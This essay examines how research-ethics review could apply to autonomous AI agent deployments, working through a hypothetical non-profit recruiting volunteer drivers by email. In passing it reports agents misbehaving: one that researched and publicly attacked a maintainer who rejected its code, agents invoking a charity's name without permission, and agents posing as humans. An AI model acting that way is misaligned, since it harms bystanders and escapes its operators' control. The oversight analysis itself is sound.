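Lawsuits can't remedy some wrongs. The people who argued with fake survivors on Reddit lost no money, and most would struggle to prove an injury that a court would recognize. A review board could have stopped the experiment merely because it treated them badly, and could have done so before anyone replied, which matters when the harm is permanent.

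Regulators can also require prior review through enforcement. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy in 2019, the settlement also required the company to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and have an outside assessor check the program. The FTC could demand something similar from an AI company, and the company would find that requirement much harder to abandon than a voluntary policy. But Facebook had to break an earlier settlement before the FTC could impose such a large fine, so this is a slow way to get a safety review.

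A government can require a company to get approval for a test and still hold it liable for any damage the test causes. Article 60 of the EU AI Act does both. Liability gives the company a reason to keep looking for problems that the authority missed.

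## Which functions carry over to agent deployments

Approval by a review board involves several jobs. Before a study starts, a board independent of the project reads the plan, identifies who could be harmed, checks that they will be asked for consent, and weighs the risks. The study can't begin until the board has done this. Once the study is running, somebody has to watch the results, report any problems, and stop it if necessary. Some of these jobs are much easier than others to do for AI agents.

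Suppose a small non-profit finds volunteers to drive elderly people to hospital appointments. It needs more drivers, so it plans to run 20 AI agents for 30 days, one for each town in its area. Each agent looks for clubs, churches and businesses and sends up to 10 emails a day, or up to 6,000 in all. The non-profit is the operator, and it rents the model from a large AI company. None of the recipients has agreed to anything.

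### A gate before the start

A review board can delay a study because researchers need something from an institution, such as a grant or access to patients. The non-profit doesn't need anyone's permission to deploy its agents and could set them up in an afternoon.

The plan for an agent deployment would tell a reviewer less than a study protocol does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers design agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. Thorough testing also costs more than most organizations that use agents can afford. A board that read "the agents will contact local groups about volunteering" would know little about what the agents might write after thousands of emails.

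Approving limits makes more sense. Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, proposes an "authority envelope" in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026). It would set out what an agent may do, to whom and with what data, and when it must stop or ask its owner. Permission to "use email" is too vague. The non-profit might allow only inquiries about volunteer driving, sent to addresses that organizations publish for that purpose. Software outside the model can enforce the restriction on addresses, which is safer than relying on the agent to follow instructions.

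As an example of what can go wrong, Schiavi describes an OpenClaw agent that offered a code change to Matplotlib, a programming library. When a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent researched him and attacked him in a post on its blog. An envelope limited to code contributions would have prevented the post if the operator had also given the agent no way to publish one.

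Approval can also end after an agent is deployed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that cover only specified actions and expire after a set time. Organizations that deploy agents would have to certify them again when the underlying model changes. Expiry is somewhat like a review board's annual review, except that the agent loses its access even if no one remembers to review it.

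### Finding out who is at risk

Researchers recruit their participants or at least define whose records they will use. The non-profit can't supply a list of names, because its agents will find recipients as they go. It can still describe the kinds of organizations they may contact and rule out some recipients, such as hospitals and private individuals.

In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, the former federal advisory committee, found that many boards already consider risks to people outside a study, although the approval criteria don't require it. As a precedent, it cited the government's compensation of the infected partners and children of the men in the Tuskegee study. It recommended that boards reduce risks to outsiders and judge them by how likely, serious and foreseeable they are, and by how directly the research causes them. But it advised boards to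 review only risks that are more than minimal, partly because of worries about "mission creep".

That threshold would leave out nearly all the non-profit's emails. SACHRP was thinking of cases such as the sexual partner of someone testing a new contraceptive, where a few people face a serious risk. Agents often spread a trivial burden over thousands of people instead. If each email takes a minute to read, the 6,000 emails take up 100 hours of strangers' time, and a board that considers them one at a time would miss that total.

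Researchers who deliberately infect volunteers must also consider outsiders who might catch the disease. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes two ways to protect outsiders without asking for everyone's consent. Researchers can isolate the volunteers while they are contagious, which brings the risk to others close to zero, or monitor the surrounding community for the infection. Isolation suits a laboratory test of agents, but the non-profit's agents must reach strangers to be useful.

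The non-profit therefore has to limit contact instead. A cap on emails to each recipient, shared by all 20 agents, would protect people better than a cap of 10 emails a day for each agent. The per-agent cap isn't enough, because an agent could send all ten to the same pastor. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes getting six emails from an agent within a minute.

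### Consent

Researchers can usually ask people for consent before doing anything to them, but an agent can't use email to get a stranger's consent before first emailing them, because the request is itself an email.

Researchers, like everyone else, could not get consent from everyone their actions affect. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, gives the example of a driver, who puts every pedestrian at a tiny risk without asking them. Even a harmless clinical trial can make parking harder for the neighbors, so giving each of them a veto would make research impossible. He argues that in a democracy the community gives its permission through the law, and that researchers who obey the law usually already have that permission.

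This is a good reason to let the non-profit write to strangers, but a weaker one for leaving agents unregulated, because drivers need licenses and their cars need number plates. Legislatures developed those rules over decades of experience with cars, and they have had very little time to develop rules for agents.

Steel also cites a stricter standard from a report on plans to infect volunteers with Zika. Under that standard, risks to bystanders are reasonable only if researchers can reduce them to nearly zero, because bystanders generally can't know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. Someone who gets an annoying email can at least delete it, but the charity Heifer didn't have that protection when AI Village's agents used its name in emails it never saw.

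The closest substitutes for consent are disclosure and a way to opt out. Each email could state at the top that an AI agent wrote it and include a link that stops all 20 agents from emailing the recipient again. Both would be easy to add, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documentation that 21 of its 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI, and business platforms generally left it to their customers to tell people.

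An opt-out can't prevent the first message, and it stops messages from only one operator. Asking people to opt in is much closer to consent. After several programmers complained about AI Village's thank-you emails, its agents started building a prototype opt-in platform, according to the project's own account in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*. But few people would sign up to hear from strangers' software, so an opt-in rule would probably end the non-profit's project.

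### Weighing risks against benefits

Research subjects take risks partly so that others can benefit from what researchers learn. *Rethinking the Regulatory Triggers for Prospective Ethics Review* (2019) proposes to make this the test for prior review, instead of whether an activity is designed to produce generalizable knowledge. Federally supported activities would need review if they exposed some people to more than minimal risk for the potential benefit of others, whether or not they were research.

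The proposal fits agents well, since the operator usually benefits and bystanders bear much of the risk. But it would not cover the non-profit, which receives no federal funding and mostly causes small annoyances.

A board could still weigh the project's benefits against the time it takes from strangers. If one email in 200 produced a driver, the project would find 30 drivers for 100 hours of strangers' time, or 3 hours and 20 minutes per driver. That seems worthwhile if each driver takes patients to appointments for a year. The board could then ask whether the project would find as many drivers by putting up notices in churches.

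If the agents were selling kitchen equipment, the board's judgment would be much harder to justify. It would have to weigh a company's sales against other people's time, and companies could reasonably object to a committee deciding whether their products deserve customers. The board would do better to ask only whether the company could get the same result while annoying people less.

### Independent judgment

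Independent review carries over most easily because it depends on the reviewers and very little on the technology. Reviewers need to know enough to judge the project, have no stake in it and be able to reject it. The non-profit could ask two people from another charity and a computer scientist from a local college to review its plan, and promise in writing not to start without their approval. Outside scrutiny of this kind is still uncommon. The index found no information about third-party testing for 23 of its 30 agents.

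Checking individual messages is a separate and tedious job. Reviewing 200 emails a day at a minute each takes more than three hours. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention. They suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer still catches them. They also recommend a reviewer who does not benefit from what the agent produces, which would rule out the employee whose job is to recruit drivers.

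### Monitoring, with the power to stop

A safety monitoring board needs a defined harm to count, the number of people exposed, prompt reports and someone who can stop the treatment. Software can easily record and count every message an agent sends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging each agent's full chain of actions under its own persistent ID, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical agents apart. Willison used AI Village's logs to trace the email that Rob Pike received.

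Harm is much harder to count. Trial patients see a doctor regularly, but most people who dislike an email delete it. The non-profit could phone a random sample of recipients to ask what they thought. Volunteers could also write some of the emails, which would show whether the agents' emails bothered people more than ordinary appeals do.

Before deploying its agents, the non-profit should make sure it can stop them. The index found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of its 30 agents, and none for four others that act autonomously. Some business platforms could not stop one agent without stopping them all. Schiavi wants the owner to have an absolute right to interrupt an agent. That right is of little use if the owner isn't watching the agent, and the person behind the Matplotlib agent later admitted that it had run with little oversight.

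### Reporting

Reporting works in drug trials because patients know whom to call, but someone who gets a strange message from an agent may not. Schiavi would require each agent to have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who answers for it, and a traceable path from its actions back to that person. The Matplotlib agent's operator contacted Shambaugh only anonymously.

A name in the message does not prove much, because an agent can give any name. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of a network intruder that identifies itself as a version of Claude, and points out that this would not show that Anthropic had told it to break in. Identifiers that outsiders can verify would be more useful. Seven of the indexed agents published stable technical identifiers that websites could check, while six used settings that made them look like ordinary people browsing the web. Only ChatGPT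 Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where they came from.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that IDs could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which matters if an operator splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. But it warns that attackers could use the same IDs to target particular agents and their users. Shapira and colleagues note that in February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, named agent identity as a priority for new standards.

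### What a quiet pilot proves

The non-profit runs a pilot of 300 emails, receives no serious complaints, and tells its reviewers that the agents are safe. The reviewers should ask how unsafe the agents could be and still, by luck, draw no serious complaints in a pilot of this size.

Let *p* be the chance that any one email leads to a serious complaint. If the emails are independent of one another, the chance that 300 in a row lead to none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This gets smaller as *p* gets larger. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a lucky run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

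(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So 300*p* is about 3, and *p* is about 0.01, or 1 percent.

The same steps show that if something has not happened in *n* trials, and *n* is fairly large, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. This is why it is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read about operations with no complications.

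At a rate of 1 percent, the full 6,000 emails would bring about 60 serious complaints. The pilot's 300 emails are too few to rule that out, though they don't show that 60 are likely, and there may be none. To lower the upper limit to 6, the non-profit would need to send 3,000 emails without a serious complaint, which is half of all the emails it plans to send.

Even the limit of 60 is optimistic, because it assumes that later emails will be like those in the pilot. In a pilot of 300 emails, each of the 20 agents sends only 15, or a day and a half of work, while each will send 300 in the full run. Most of AI Village's agents started out fairly accurate too, and a short pilot can easily miss a fault that takes a week to appear.

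The emails may not be independent either. If the pilot sent ten emails to each of 30 organizations, an organization that tolerated the first email probably tolerated the rest. The pilot is then closer to 30 trials than 300, and the limit rises to about 10 percent.

A change of model is worse. If the provider replaces the model on day 12, the pilot tested a different system, and strictly speaking *n* goes back to zero. The same is true if the non-profit changes the agents' goal to asking for donations, which people may resent more than a request for drivers. If the change is small, the old results may still be a rough guide, but the rule of three doesn't measure how rough.

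Complaints also undercount harm. If only one in ten people with a serious grievance complains, a 1 percent limit on complaints allows serious grievances from 10 percent of the emails, or 600 in all.

### Conditions a board might set

A board that wanted to let the invented project go ahead could approve it on these conditions:

- Every email names the person at the non-profit who answers for the agents. That person can stop all of them at any time.
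- Every email says in its first line that an AI agent wrote it, and has a link for opting out.
- The agents write only to addresses that organizations publish for inquiries. Nobody gets more than one email and one reminder, from all 20 agents together, unless they reply.
- The agents may not say that another organization supports the project unless a person has checked that it does.
- The non-profit keeps the same model and goal throughout. If either changes, the agents stop until they have completed a new pilot.
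- For the first five days, someone who is not in charge of recruiting drivers reads every email before it goes out. After that she reads one in ten, and the non-profit sometimes slips in a dummy email with an error to see if she notices.
- The non-profit keeps full logs and sends the board its figures for emails, complaints and opt-outs twice a week.

The board would also need to define a serious complaint and set a stopping rule based on that definition. It could call a complaint serious if the email revealed private information, made a false statement about a real person or organization, was presented as written by a human, or went to someone who had opted out. One serious complaint would pause the agent responsible until a person had found the cause. Three serious complaints in any block of 1,000 emails, or about five days' work, would pause all 20 agents, and only the board could restart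 them.

These numbers are a judgment, but the board can calculate how often the rule would cause a pause. If the true rate is 1 percent, a block of 1,000 emails will produce about ten serious complaints, and the chance of at least three is more than 99 percent. If the rate is one in 2,000, which the board considers acceptable, the chance of pausing everything needlessly is about 1.4 percent in each block, or 8 percent over the six blocks. That would be rather high for a drug trial that might lose a good treatment, but here a needless pause only delays the search for drivers by a few days.

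Late complaints are a bigger problem. If 1 percent of emails lead to a serious complaint, the third such complaint would on average concern the 300th email, which goes out on the second day. If people take two days to complain, the agents will have sent another 400 emails by the time the non-profit hears about it. Starting with 5 agents instead of 20 would reduce that to 100.

### Who would apply

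The non-profit has an office and a reputation to protect, so it would probably apply for review if the law required it, but a hobbyist might not. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) reports that by March 2026, OpenClaw had more stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them, than any other software project on the site, excluding collections of links and similar projects. Anyone can download OpenClaw and start an agent the same day.

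The operator chooses the agent's goal and tools, so the operator is the natural applicant. The industry seems to agree that operators should be responsible. Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* describes companies making people responsible for the agents they run. But many hobbyists would not know that they had to apply, and usually nobody would notice if they didn't.

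Providers are much easier to find than operators, and they can close an operator's account. But a provider that applied for board approval on behalf of all its customers would have to vouch for people it knows nothing about, and it can't cut off a model that someone has downloaded.

"Platform" could mean the project that distributes the agent software or the service on which the agent acts. OpenClaw, an example of the first kind, is now a foundation sponsored by OpenAI, according to *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum* (Tews and Kolpakov, 2026). The foundation could ship the software with disclosure and a contact limit switched on. Some users would switch them off, but many would never change the settings. Email services and forums, which are the second kind, can block an agent wherever its model runs. They can stop someone from sending 200 emails an hour even though they don't know the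 operator's goal.

The best arrangement is probably for the operator to apply for approval, and for providers and services to refuse large deployments that don't have it. Providers and services would need a reliable way to recognize an approved agent. *How to Count AIs* similarly argues that, under licensing, people can tell they are dealing with a licensed developer's agent only if they can trace each interaction back to that developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* would have developers build the system of credentials, the organizations that deploy agents manage them, and cloud companies make sure that a stolen credential doesn't work anywhere else.

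### Reviewing a class of deployments once

If 10,000 organizations ran projects like the non-profit's and a board spent two hours on each, the reviews would take 20,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten people. Most of that time would be spent on applications with the same content.

A board or regulator could instead approve a whole class of deployments, such as agents that write only to organizations' published addresses, say that they are AI, contact nobody more than twice and stop when asked. An operator whose project fit the class would register it and follow those conditions, without waiting for a decision. The Common Rule's exemptions already work roughly like this.

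Class review also handles totals better. In 10,000 separate reviews, each reviewer would see 6,000 fairly harmless emails, and none would have to consider all 60 million. Whoever approves the whole class can limit the total, or at least notice it.

Operators in the same class could also pool their results, which would help when pilots are small. If fifty of them used the same model for the same purpose and each sent 6,000 emails without a serious complaint, the upper limit on the rate of serious complaints, by the rule of three, would be one in 100,000 emails. No single operator of this size could establish so low a limit before starting.

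The index found that nearly all the agents it covered relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a board could learn something about many products by testing a few models. But a fault the board missed could appear in thousands of approved deployments at once. An agent's tools and goals matter as much as its model. If the non-profit gave its agents a bank card, they would belong in a different class.

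Operators would be tempted to describe their projects as simpler than they are, so somebody would have to inspect a sample of them. A board should still review a project individually if it fits no class or involves more than minimal risk. Agents that hide that they are AI, or that talk to strangers about their health, should be reviewed individually too.

### The case for extending review

Calo's complaint that a psychologist needs permission and a company doesn't also applies to agents. People who receive an agent's emails are no safer when the sender wants money rather than knowledge, and a company will probably send far more emails than a professor would. Lawsuits rarely help because most of the harms are too small to sue over, so prior review may be the only stage at which anyone considers the recipients.

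Critics can reply that the professor should face less review, rather than the company facing more. The evidence that boards prevent harm is thin. *Exempting All Minimal-Risk Research from IRB Review* discusses a 2009 proposal by Kim and colleagues to stop reviewing minimal-risk studies, because they thought the reviews did too little good to justify their high cost.

That reply works well when the emails are harmless, but much less well for an AI that poses as a trauma counselor, or for a test in which agents with some safeguards turned off learn to attack software. In those cases, a few ordinary questions beforehand could have led to easy precautions, regardless of how useful review boards are on average.

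### The case against

Most of the people who applied for review would already be careful. The non-profit would fill in the forms and be delayed by a month, during which some of its patients would miss their appointments. A spammer would not apply, so people would get about as much spam as before. The rule could make things worse if it discouraged responsible operators, because others learn what goes wrong from their records. Hamburger's objection to requiring permission before speech would also apply.

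Class approval removes most of the delay, because the non-profit could register in a few minutes. Limits in the software and at email services would stop some of the people who never apply, though determined spammers will get around them, as they do now.

The objection about speech is the hardest to answer. It is strong against any rule that has a committee read the messages of a private person's agent before it sends them. It is much weaker against a limit on how many strangers an agent may contact in a day, because officials can enforce that limit without reading the messages. American law already restricts automated phone calls.

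### Research, products and private use

If a university deploys agents for research, an existing review board can do most of what is needed. It can question a named investigator and refuse permission. It would have to consider people outside the study more fully than the approval criteria require, and ask for a stopping rule even when the risk to each person is small.

A commercial agent has no end date, and approving every new version separately would take too long. Conditions set for a whole class of agents, a gradual release and mandatory incident reports would work better. But if a company wants to test something on the public that it would not be willing to sell, such as an agent with its safeguards removed, it is running an experiment and should have to answer the same questions as a university.

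People who use an agent to book a table or answer their relatives' emails should not have to apply for approval. The provider's terms, the software's default limits and ordinary law can deal with most of what goes wrong. But one person at home can now contact as many strangers as a company can, so for private use, the number of people an agent contacts would be a better trigger for review than the operator's purpose. A hobbyist whose agent writes to five strangers a day would not need review, but one whose agents write to 5,000 is running a mass mailing, which her email service can detect without asking its purpose.
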